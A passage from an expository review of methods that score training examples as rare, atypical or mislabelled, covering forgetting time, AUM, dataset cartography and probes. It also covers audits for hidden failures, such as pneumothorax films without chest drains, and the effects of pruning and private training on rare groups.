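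Without augmentation, the probabilities of the atypical and shuffled pictures increasingly overlapped as training went on. When the researchers augmented everything, the atypical pictures moved up the ranking and the shuffled ones stayed at the bottom until late in training, when the network began to memorise them. Targeted augmentation kept the two groups separate throughout. George and colleagues say the approach leaves the scores of irreducibly uncertain examples unchanged, but this is true only until memorisation begins.

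This works even though a flipped copy of the aeroplane has the same wrong label, probably because the network can fit the aeroplane only by linking "bird" to some accidental detail, such as a cloud in one corner. Random crops often remove that detail, but most of them keep the shape of the gull's wings.

The paper supports the separation only with plots and does not report how often an atypical picture outranks a shuffled one, so its method is hard to compare with others. Compared with augmenting everything, targeted augmentation raised test accuracy by 15.4 and 8.4 points on the two CIFAR-10 versions but lowered it by 5.5 and 4.0 points on the CIFAR-100 versions.

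### What further training erases

Another approach is to stop training on a picture and measure how long the network keeps predicting its label. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) divide the training set into two random halves, train a network on the first until it fits every label, then continue training on the second alone. A first-half picture's forgetting time is the epoch in the second stage after which the network never again predicts the recorded label. Its learning time is the epoch in the first stage after which the network always predicts that label.

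A linear classifier with two labels, coded as +1 and −1, shows why a wrong label should go first. The margin of a first-half picture is $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$, which is positive when the classifier gives the recorded label. A training step on a second-half picture $(x_j,y_j)$ adds $\eta c_j y_j x_j$ to the weights, where $c_j$ is positive and shrinks as the classifier fits that picture. The margin of the first-half picture therefore changes by

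$$\eta\, c_j\, y_i y_j\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

Suppose the second half has 1,000 pictures, including 100 ordinary aeroplanes, $\eta c_j$ stays at 0.02, and the gull and the mislabelled aeroplane both start with a margin of 3. The mislabelled aeroplane has an overlap $x_i\cdot x_j$ of 1 with each of the 100 aeroplanes and the opposite label, so its margin falls by 2 per epoch and turns negative in the second epoch. The gull resembles nothing in the second half. Its overlaps with the pictures are due to chance, each about 0.05 in size and either positive or negative. They mostly cancel, so its margin drifts by roughly $0.02\times0.05\times\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx0.03$ per epoch. Even if the drift is downwards, its margin stays positive for about 95 epochs.

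Maini and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear models with far more weights than examples, assuming that the second half contains no rare or mislabelled pictures. With unlimited further training, the model forgets the rare pictures too, so the useful signal is how soon it forgets each picture.

The researchers tested the method on neural networks by changing 10% of the labels to random wrong ones. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a mislabelled example as more suspect than a correctly labelled one. Average accuracy and average confidence come from the first stage of training. The last column combines the rankings by learning time and forgetting time. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

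| Dataset | Learning time | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Forgetting time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Forgetting time beats the alternatives only on Imagenette in Maini and colleagues' results, although they write that it does so on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, average confidence does slightly better and needs no second stage. The combined ranking is still an improvement, which suggests that forgetting time contains information that the first stage lacks.

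That information matters most for rare pictures. Maini and colleagues merged the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 larger ones, each with five subgroups of between 32 and 500 pictures. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, but forgetting time hardly did. In a second experiment, they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with the much simpler MNIST digits. The network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled pictures but forgot them more slowly. A picture that is learned late and soon forgotten is therefore probably mislabelled, while one that is learned late and retained is more likely to be rare or complex. But even the smallest subgroup in the first experiment had about 16 pictures in each half, so that experiment does not cover a gull that is the only one of its kind.

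Maini and colleagues got results consistent with this when they removed pictures from the training set. Removing the pictures the network learned last reduced test accuracy more than removing pictures at random. Removing those it forgot first did less harm than random removal even when no label errors had been added, and improved accuracy when some had.

The method depends on the learning rate in the second stage. A very low rate can let the network fit the new half without forgetting anything, and a very high rate may make it forget everything. At ordinary rates, forgetting times from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

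### A label that means nothing

A ranking doesn't say where the mislabelled pictures end. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) find a cut-off by adding pictures whose labels they know to be false. They use the margin between the raw score for the recorded label and the highest other raw score, averaged over $T$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f_y(x;\theta_t) - \max_{k\ne y} f_k(x;\theta_t)\Big].$$

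The AUM method moves $N/(c+1)$ randomly chosen pictures into an invented extra class, where $N$ is the number of pictures and $c$ the number of classes. For the 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures used for training, this is about 4,090. These pictures have nothing in common, so the network can fit the extra label only by memorising it. Any other picture whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of this group counts as mislabelled. Training stops before the first cut in the learning rate, when the network has not yet memorised much. A second run puts different pictures in the extra class, so that those used in the first can be checked too. Together, the two runs take about as much computation as training one network normally.

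The next table shows the results of both methods for the two familiar pictures and a third. It uses invented margins and an assumed cut-off of −1.5. The third picture is a gull gliding with straight wings, which looks rather like an aeroplane. It has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the 100 aeroplanes in the second half.

| Picture | Margins at five epochs | AUM | Forgotten in epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
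| Gull seen from below | −1.0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.0 | 1.3 | about 95, or never |
| Aeroplane labelled "bird" | −3.0, −4.0, −4.0, −2.0, 1.0 | −2.4 | 2 |
| Gliding gull | −2.5, −3.0, −2.5, −1.0, 1.0 | −1.6 | 4 |

The first two cases are easy to tell apart. The network is slow to learn the gull from below because little else in the data helps it, while hundreds of other pictures push it away from the aeroplane's label. Those same pictures push it away from the gliding gull's label, so AUM flags that label even though it is correct. The gliding gull's forgetting time is also much closer to the aeroplane's than to the other gull's.

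Both methods measure conflict with the labels of similar pictures, and a rare picture can also conflict with them. Maini and colleagues saw this in a network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes. The network was relying on the background, so the first pictures it forgot included correctly labelled horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones.

### Maps and known examples

The next two methods use the whole record of training. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on four text datasets and plotted each example by its confidence and variability. Confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the recorded label over the epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability.

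If the probability the network assigns to an example's label goes 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 during training, the confidence is 0.59 and the variability is 0.34. If it goes 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, they are 0.05 and 0.03. We would expect the first pattern from a rare example that the network eventually learns, and the second from a mislabelled one. But the difference depends on when training stops, because with enough extra epochs the network would memorise the second example too, and its variability would rise.

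Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn" and find that many of them have wrong labels. But most of this group can't be mislabelled, because a model trained on mostly wrong labels would not have beaten one trained on a random selection. On WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two possible words to fill it, a model trained on only the third of examples with the lowest confidence got 77.9% of validation sentences right, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full set.

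In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, low confidence often went with disagreement among the people who labelled the pair. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about disagreement. Low confidence therefore seems to reflect irreducible uncertainty as well as labelling mistakes, which limits what we can infer from the map about any single example.

Siddiqui and colleagues avoid interpreting such numbers by adding small groups of known examples, called probes, to the training data and looking for other examples that behave like them. The five groups, of 250 training examples each, are typical pictures, atypical pictures, pictures with random labels, pictures with added noise, and pure noise with random labels. For each remaining example, they record the loss at the end of each epoch and find the 20 probes with the closest loss curves. If 14 of the 20 are atypical and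 six have random labels, the example gets a 70% probability of being atypical and a 30% probability of being mislabelled.

Probes have a practical advantage over a fixed cut-off because they go through the same training run as the other examples. They can also cover several problems at once. On ImageNet, the loss curves of the probe groups differed clearly, and the network learned typical pictures fastest and randomly labelled ones slowest.

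The atypical group is the weak point, because Siddiqui and colleagues fill it with the pictures that have the lowest C-scores, and mislabelled pictures have low C-scores too. According to Seedat and colleagues, more than 5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. That is tens of thousands of training pictures, so the 250 with the lowest C-scores could include many with wrong labels. The method would then treat natural label errors as atypical examples and compare them with artificial errors. The pictures that it matched to random labels included wrongly labelled digital watches, but also pictures where the object was barely visible and others with several objects, for which more than one label would have been fair.

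### Random flips and plausible errors

Most of these tests used random wrong labels, as Agarwal and colleagues did for VoG. Of the 18 methods that Seedat and colleagues reviewed, only Cleanlab had a published quantitative test on errors that depend on the individual picture. People mostly confuse classes that look alike, and these errors are harder to find than random ones because each is supported by more errors of the same kind.

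We can use AUM to work out why. With softmax probabilities, the difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset have wrong labels, and that before the network memorises anything, it gives each label a probability equal to its frequency among birds. For a bird in the invented eleventh class, that class has a probability of 1/11 and "bird" has $0.6\times10/11$, so the margin is $\ln(1/6)\approx-1.8$.

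| Where the wrong labels go | Margin of a mislabelled bird | Below −1.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over nine classes | $\ln(0.044/0.6)\approx-2.6$ | yes |
| All to "dog" | $\ln(0.4/0.6)\approx-0.4$ | no |

When all the mislabelled birds have the same wrong label, they look better than the examples in the invented class, and the method misses them. Pleiss and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. When 40% of the labels were replaced at random, removing the flagged pictures cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained only on correct labels. When 40% of the labels were instead changed to the next class, removing the flagged pictures cut the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, compared with 10.8% for correct labels alone.

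The method still worked well when 20% of the labels were moved to the next class. The calculation would have predicted poor results there too, so it is too pessimistic, perhaps because the real cut-off is the 99th percentile of the invented class rather than its average.

Pleiss and colleagues think systematic errors at such a high rate are uncommon in practice. That is probably true of whole classes, but the same reasoning applies to a small group within a class. If somebody labelled four out of ten gliding gulls "aeroplane", the error rate among gliding gulls would be 40%, even if the bird class as a whole had hardly any errors. People are also most likely to mislabel pictures from rare groups, so the two problems these methods try to separate will often occur together. Seedat and colleagues mostly tested one type of hardness at a time and left combinations largely to later work.

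AUM and the confidence measure from cartography were among the best performers in one benchmark of hardness scores. The benchmark leaves out forgetting time because that score requires further training on a second dataset. The researchers also warn that no score can show which type of hardness a dataset contains.

### Errors that were already there

Testing a method on natural errors is harder, because somebody has to find out which labels are wrong. Pleiss and colleagues instead removed the flagged pictures from six datasets, trained new networks on the rest and measured their test error. Two of the six, WebVision50 and Clothing100K, consist of pictures from web searches, with labels that nobody had checked.

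| Dataset | Share removed (%) | Test error with all data (%) | Test error after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| Clothing100K | 16.7 | 35.8 | 33.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9 | 49.3 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 | 33.0 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | 2.7 | 24.2 | 24.4 |

The lower error shows that the removed pictures did not help the network on balance. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that most of them were mislabelled, but this is hard to reconcile with the error rates that Seedat and colleagues cite. By those rates, under 0.5% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, so at least five in six of the pictures removed from it must have had correct labels. On ImageNet, more than 5% of the labels are wrong, so the method can have found at most about half of the mislabelled pictures. Average test error also can't show whether the network got worse on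 the rare groups that lost pictures.

Maini and colleagues list ten film-review sentences that a language model forgot within three epochs of second-stage training. All ten have the wrong label, including "Lacks depth", which is labelled positive. It is unclear from the main text whether these errors were already in the dataset or were added for the experiment.

In the most direct check, from *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, choosing only examples that were easy for the model. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one using only variability scored 70%. This was about the easiest test possible, since a flipped easy example contradicts what the model has learned from the other examples.

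They then ran the same classifier on the original labels, and two of the researchers labelled a sample again without seeing the recorded labels or the classifier's output. Of the flagged SNLI pairs, 76% turned out to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. For WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%. (They report drawing 50 examples from each group, but also that the classifier flagged only 31 WinoGrande sentences, so the number behind the 67% is unclear.)

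On natural errors, the classifier was right about two thirds to three quarters of the time, which is respectable but well below its perfect score on the artificial ones. The larger problem is the faulty examples it didn't flag. It flagged about 15,000 of some 500,000 SNLI pairs, and if 76% of those were faulty, it found 11,400. But if 4% of the remaining 485,000 were also faulty, it missed 19,400, or nearly two thirds of the total. In WinoGrande, a 13% rate among about 40,000 unflagged sentences would mean 5,200 faulty ones, and the classifier found at most 31. These estimates are rough, since the 4% rests on about two examples out of 50, and many of the missed items may be ambiguous rather than wrong. Still, the short list of flagged examples is a good place to start checking labels, but the lack of a flag is little reason to trust one.

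## Finding and explaining failures on rare cases

A short list of difficult examples can help people correct labels, and it may also help explain why a network with good average accuracy fails on one small group. In medicine, that group can include the patients who most need treatment.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched published results.

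A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When the network predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if the film showed a drain and 60% if it didn't. The network was partly detecting drains, which are a treatment for pneumothorax. Treated cases are usually harmless and untreated ones can kill, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a warning.

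The average hid this because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. (The three AUROCs don't quite fit together. If all of them used the same films of people without a pneumothorax, the overall figure would be $0.8\times0.94+0.2\times0.77\approx0.91$, so the team probably compared the groups with different films.)

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, where a class contains subsets that nobody has labelled and the network does badly on some of them. They expected four causes and found examples of each: rarity, faint visual signs, poor labels, and misleading cues such as the drain.

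| Group | Share of its class | Suspected cause | Result for the group | Result for the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical hip fractures | 13% | rarity | 91.1% detected | 98.1% detected |
| Subtle hip fractures | 6% | faint signs | 90.0% detected | 98.1% detected |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | poor labels, faint signs | AUROC 0.76 | AUROC 0.91 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 20% | misleading cue | AUROC 0.77 | AUROC 0.87 |

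The hip-fracture network missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about seven of those 12 were among the 81 cervical fractures. A group on which a network fails can also be common. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal limb X-rays, but the recorded labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

For the hips and limbs, a radiologist listed the subgroups in advance and labelled them, which takes a lot of time and misses any group the radiologist didn't think of. For the drains, the team looked through the errors instead, which needs no list but depends on somebody noticing the pattern.

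Difficulty scores could guide that search, although Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test them. A network that relies on drains should fit the treated films early and the untreated ones late, so the untreated films would have a high cumulative loss and rank among the most difficult in their class.

### An audit with a budget of 1,000 pictures

An audit based on difficulty scores has five steps:

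1. Score every example, averaging over several training runs.
2. Inspect the highest-scoring examples in each class, along with a few random ones.
3. Sort the odd examples into groups that a person can describe.
4. Gather new examples of each group and measure the network's error on them.
5. For each group, decide whether to collect more data, correct labels or let the system decline to answer.

How much the second step finds depends on the score's hit rate. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) report good hit rates for ordinary photographs in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 ordinary networks on ImageNet and 30 pruned ones, in which most of the weights are set to zero. They flagged a test image if the most common answer differed between the two sets of networks. With 90% of the weights set to zero, they flagged 10.27% of the test images. In a separate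 study, 85 people described 1,230 flagged and unflagged images without knowing which were which.

Suppose a dataset has 100 classes and somebody has time to inspect 1,000 images. They choose eight flagged images and two random ones from each class. The last two columns are based on the rates from the human study, assuming the study used the images flagged at 90% pruning.

| What people found | Flagged images (%) | Other images (%) | Expected in 800 flagged | Expected in 200 random |
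|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05 | 8.90 | 160 | 20 |
| Several objects | 59.15 | 39.53 | 473 | 83 |
| Hard to tell from a similar class | 43.55 | 8.90 | 348 | 25 |
| Drawing, sculpture or other depiction | 5.76 | 3.43 | 46 | 7 |
| Blur, frame or other corruption | 13.72 | 14.37 | 110 | 29 |

The audit should find about 180 label problems, compared with 100 if all 1,000 pictures were chosen at random. It does three times as well as random inspection for pictures that resemble a neighbouring class, but no better for corrupted ones. At these rates, ImageNet's 50,000 test images contain about 5,000 label problems, but only about 1,000 of them are in the flagged set.

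An auditor needs the 200 random pictures to tell whether a problem is common among flagged pictures or common everywhere. Blur corrupts more than a hundred of the flagged pictures, but it also corrupts the same proportion of the random ones, so it doesn't seem to explain why pictures were flagged. Hit rates will differ for memorisation scores and VoG, so an auditor who uses one of those should count the hits in both samples and adjust how many pictures go in each.

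### From odd pictures to groups

Two of the eight flagged bird pictures might show gulls from below. That would suggest a group, but two pictures are too few to establish that the network fails on it. The next step is to find more pictures of gulls from below, including those with low scores.

Clustering the network's internal representations can speed this up, though not reliably. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues split each class into two to five clusters and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. For pneumothorax, 17% of the films in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would probably have spotted the difference. For the limb X-rays, the clusters differed by only three or four percentage points in their share of metal implants or degenerative disease.

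*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to one reason why clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the label, such as how a scanner was set up. If such a difference still causes errors, the network's representations may not separate the affected images from the others. Patient data doesn't always help either, because the groups a network fails on may not match the categories a hospital records, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes.

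The error rate has to come from new pictures because the audit selected the old ones for being difficult. If the two gulls scored high partly because they were blurred, the network's errors on them are weak evidence of how often it gets gulls wrong in general. The new sample should therefore include any picture of a gull from below, however easy it looks.

If the network mislabels 20 of 50 new gulls, its error rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 54%. That clearly exceeds an error rate of 10% for birds as a whole. If the rate for gulls were 15%, it would take about 200 pictures to measure it to within five percentage points. If one bird photograph in a hundred shows a gull from below, finding 200 of them at random would require about 20,000 bird photographs. A deliberate search is faster, but it may favour clear pictures and make the group look easier than it is.

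### Collect, relabel or abstain

Collecting more data is the natural remedy when a group is rare but correctly labelled. It would not help much with degenerative joint disease until the existing labels are corrected, because new X-rays labelled in the same way would repeat the same omissions.

Abstaining makes sense when errors have serious consequences and a person can take over. On ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues found that ordinary networks labelled 39.81% of the flagged images correctly and 81.20% of the others. Out of every 1,000 images, a system that passed the flagged ones to a person would hand over 103 and avoid about 62 errors. Handing over 103 random images would avoid about 24. The network mislabels only about 27% of the top tenth of images by VoG, so handing those over would avoid hardly more errors than a random choice.

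This advantage requires running 60 networks on every new picture, while VoG requires a few checkpoints of one network. The advantage also follows partly from the definition, because when the two sets of networks give different answers, at most one answer can be right. With only two possible labels, exactly one is right, so an accuracy near 50% is unsurprising. In a two-label test of whether a celebrity has blond hair, ordinary networks correctly classified 50.41% of the flagged photographs and 94.10% of a general sample.

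A fourth option is to change the training method. Some methods minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, but *Beyond Metadata* points out that they assume the groups are known or can be approximated. The audit can supply those groups.

### Pruned networks

Feldman's theory predicts that restricting memorisation will mostly harm rare subpopulations. Pruning may restrict memorisation because it reduces a network's capacity by removing the weights closest to zero. Companies use it to fit networks onto phones and other small devices.

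When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from their networks, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.68% to 72.60%. To find out whether accuracy fell equally in all classes, they used a $t$-test for each class to compare its accuracy, relative to the average, between the ordinary and pruned networks.

| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant change | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
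| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

With 1,000 classes and a threshold of $p\le0.05$, about 50 classes would show a significant change by chance. The results for 30% pruning and 16-bit storage are therefore weak evidence of any effect, but the 637 classes at 90% pruning are far more than chance would produce. Some of those classes improved relative to the average. The losses were larger than the gains and affected fewer classes, so the average understates the damage to the worst-affected classes.

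The last column also contains a lot of noise. Storing weights in 16 bits barely changes a network, yet 2,019 images were flagged. Many of these are probably close votes, where the majority can change from one set of 30 networks to another. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by measuring a distance, which is the sum of the differences between the original and compressed networks' votes for each label. A change from 16–14 to 14–16 flips the majority but has a distance of only $2+2=4$, while a change from 30–0 to 16–14 keeps the majority and has a distance of 28. The method doesn't work on training images if every network fits them perfectly, because the votes are then identical.

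Their main experiment used CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs behind the blond-hair test. Blond men make up 0.85% of its training set and blond women 14%. The paper reports that with 95% of the weights removed, the share of non-blond people labelled blond rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. Converting these and the other relative changes into error rates makes the results look less one-sided:

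| Error rate | Men, before (%) | Men, after (%) | Women, before (%) | Women, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93 | 1.39 | 4.12 | 4.38 |
| Blond people missed | 62.65 | 67.9 | 19.09 | 26.8 |
| All errors | 2.37 | 2.95 | 7.15 | 8.91 |

The 49.54% increase amounts to less than half a percentage point, and it concerns non-blond men, who are common. For blond men, the rare group, pruning raised the share that the networks missed by 5.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for blond women. But pruning reduced the number of blond men recognised by 14%, and the number of blond women by 10%. Whether pruning hurt the rare group more therefore depends on which measure we use. The unpruned networks already missed nearly two thirds of blond men, so pruning is not the main reason for that failure.

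*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) likewise found that both ordinary and pruned networks exaggerate biases in the data. It also questions some of CelebA's labels. People find it hard to judge whether someone has a "pointy nose", and the usual cropping often removes the necktie that a network is supposed to detect. Errors on such attributes may have little to do with rarity.

None of these experiments measured memorisation scores. Their results are consistent with pruned networks memorising less, but a pruned network may also do worse on unusual pictures because its general features are poorer. Hooker and colleagues' 2019 results on corrupted images suggest that this happens. At 90% pruning, accuracy on pictures with one kind of added noise fell by 40% relative to ordinary networks, a drop that memorising a few rare examples would hardly have prevented.

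### Private training

In differentially private training, one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The version used in practice also allows a tiny additional change $\delta$, which raises the limit on a memorisation score slightly, from $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ to $1-e^{-\epsilon}(1-\delta)$.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes stochastic gradient descent by limiting the length of each example's parameter gradient and then adding random noise to the update. It replaces each gradient $g$ with $g/\max(1,\lVert g\rVert/C)$, which shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$. In the earlier example, the gradients of the ordinary bird, the gull from below and the mislabelled aeroplane had lengths of about 6, 46 and 69. Setting $C=1$ shortens all three to 1, so the gull loses the extra influence that would have helped the network learn it. The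 ordinary bird loses influence too, but hundreds of similar birds have gradients in much the same direction, and their combined effect can stand out from the noise, while the effect of the gull's gradient alone can't.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) credits Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov with first showing, in 2019, that private training reduced accuracy much more for minority classes than for majority classes.

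To explain such results, Zhang and colleagues analyse a two-layer network whose inputs combine a signal shared by the whole class with a noise pattern that varies between examples but has some class-specific structure. A network can classify an unusual example using patterns memorised from similar ones. In their analysis, shortening the gradients and adding noise to them both weaken this memorisation.

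They also derive upper bounds on the test error for all examples and for long-tailed ones. The bound for long-tailed examples rises faster as the privacy noise increases, so they conclude that private training harms these examples more. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the bounds alone, because the actual error on long-tailed examples could be far below its bound. The definition of long-tailed also favours this conclusion, because it selects the examples whose noise patterns align best with the weights of a non-private network, and that network's performance has the most room to fall on these examples.

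Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which they ranked test images by how much each adds to the variation within its class. Accuracy was nearly the same at both ends of the ranking when models were trained without privacy, but clearly lower for the unusual images when they were trained with it. The privacy settings were $\epsilon=8$ and $\delta=0.00001$, which in theory allow a memorisation score of up to 0.9997. Since this formal guarantee permits almost any amount of memorisation, the loss of accuracy comes from the shortened gradients and the noise.

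More examples of the group should help here, since 100 gulls would together push the weights. Making the data more unusual may not help. In the theory, more atypical examples can lower the error bound in ordinary training, but this benefit disappears once the privacy noise is large enough.

### Wrong steps in chains of thought

Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and one wrong token can make the later steps wrong. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether memorisation causes such errors. Its measure, STIM, differs from a memorisation score and applies to single tokens.

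For each token the model writes, STIM takes the 20 most likely candidates and calculates the rank correlation between the model's probabilities for them and how often each occurs with the same context in the training text. It does this for three kinds of context: the words immediately before the token, influential words in the question, and influential words in the answer so far. The score is the highest of the three correlations. In one example, the model miscounted the fruits in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times". For the token "5", the candidates' probabilities had a correlation of 0.81 with how often each candidate follows "appearing" in the training text.

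A high STIM score therefore means that the model's preferences match common phrases. By contrast, common phrases have low counterfactual memorisation scores, because they appear in many other documents.

Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B on four tasks, each with an ordinary version and a long-tail version that used rarer words, unfamiliar numbers or an unusual instruction.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, long tail (%) | STIM scores in the long tail |
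|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems in mathematics | 82.0 | 25.6 | higher |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8 | 39.3 | higher |
| Counting fruits in a list | 43.1 | 19.2 | similar |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7 | 53.1 | higher |

In the long-tail versions, wrong steps scored higher than correct ones, while in the ordinary versions correct steps scored higher. This suggests that the model falls back on familiar patterns when a problem is unfamiliar. The reversal makes sense because a common phrase is often the right one in a familiar problem.

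In the long-tail version of the capitalisation task, however, the model had to capitalise only the last word of a title, and its accuracy doubled even though STIM scores rose. Higher scores therefore don't always come with more errors, and the score can't by itself explain the failures in the other tasks. It is more useful for finding mistakes. Within a faulty step, the highest-scoring token was one of the wrong ones about 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. GPT-4o labelled which tokens were wrong, so these figures also depend on how accurate its labels are.

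### A network that fails more and memorises less

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a network that does badly on new data seems to have memorised less of its training data, the opposite of what one might expect. They trained networks to detect prostate tumours in small image tiles of tissue. Some networks used colour photographs of stained tissue, and others used infrared images of the same tissue, which record its chemistry in ten channels.

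The networks trained directly on infrared images reached a test accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for those trained on photographs of stained tissue, although the infrared images should have been at least as informative. When the team used another network to convert the infrared images into artificial photographs of stained tissue, a classifier trained on the results was almost as accurate as one trained on real photographs.

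Oh and colleagues trace this to the networks' reliance on a simple cue, the average infrared spectrum of a tile. That spectrum is enough to classify most tiles, so the networks learned little about the shape or texture of the tissue. Reducing each infrared image to a single spectrum lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while the same treatment of the photographs lowered it by more than 20 points. The infrared networks were especially poor at finding tumours that filled only a small part of a tile, because averaging over the tile dilutes their signal.

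To estimate memorisation, the team ranked the training tiles by difficulty, combining measures that included how late a network learned a tile and how often it forgot it. They removed the hardest 5%, trained new networks and compared accuracy on the removed tiles with and without training on them. By this measure, memorisation was 4.9 percentage points higher for the photographs. Removing the tiles raised the infrared networks' test accuracy by 2.36 points, while the other networks' test accuracy stayed fairly stable. Oh and colleagues conclude that the infrared networks relied more on misleading patterns that many tiles share.

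The gap between training and test accuracy, 11.2 points for infrared images and 6.2 for photographs, need not contradict this. The average memorisation score should equal the gap when training and test examples come from the same source, but here the test tiles came from different patients. When a single tile is left out, the network still trains on other tiles from the same patient. It can use some peculiarity of that patient to label the missing tile correctly, so the tile's memorisation score is low, but the peculiarity doesn't help it label tiles from other patients.

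The evidence for less memorisation covers only the hardest 5% of tiles, and the 95% interval for the infrared networks' test accuracy was about five points either way, so a gain of 2.36 points could be partly chance. The explanation is still useful because it suggests a different remedy. Giving extra weight to the examples that a first network got wrong raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Combining the infrared images with the artificial photographs, which made shape and texture easier to use, raised it by 8.3 points.

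### From a score to a cause

A memorisation score describes a training example, so it doesn't explain why a network fails on new ones. The gull's score of 0.89 shows that networks need to train on that picture to label it correctly, but not why they mislabel other gulls. The data may contain too few gulls, some of the other gulls may have wrong labels, or the networks may associate blue backgrounds with aeroplanes.

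Influence estimates can help narrow down the cause of an error, since they connect a training picture to particular test pictures. Feldman and Zhang's removal experiment confirmed that such links are real. But the estimates explain correct predictions that rely on a training example, and a gull that the network still gets wrong may have no influential example. To find the cause of that error, an auditor has to change the suspected cause. They can add 50 gulls, correct the labels or paste the same gulls onto other backgrounds, then retrain where necessary and see which change lowers the error.

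A group that is missing from the training data has no memorisation scores, so an audit of that data can't find it. VoG can score new pictures of such a group, but in the test by Agarwal and colleagues it barely picked out objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Testing on data from another source is the more reliable way to find missing groups.

Failures caused by misleading cues are even harder to find, because the failing group can have low scores. Suppose networks correctly label an X-ray with a chest drain 99% of the time when it is in the training set and 97% of the time when it is left out. Its memorisation score is only 0.02, because networks can learn from hundreds of other X-rays to associate drains with pneumothorax. On an X-ray of the same patient taken an hour earlier, before treatment, the network might miss the pneumothorax half the time. The low score is accurate, but it only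 shows that the other training data is enough to get the label right, not whether the network relies on the lung or the drain.

Leaving out every film with a drain, or editing out the drains, would expose the problem, but somebody first has to suspect the drains. Low VoG scores may help with that, since they also pointed to the red apples and the SNLI sentences about sleeping. Nearly all the lowest-scoring pneumothorax films might likewise show a drain. An auditor could therefore set aside part of the budget for the easiest pictures in each class and look for any shared feature unrelated to the label.
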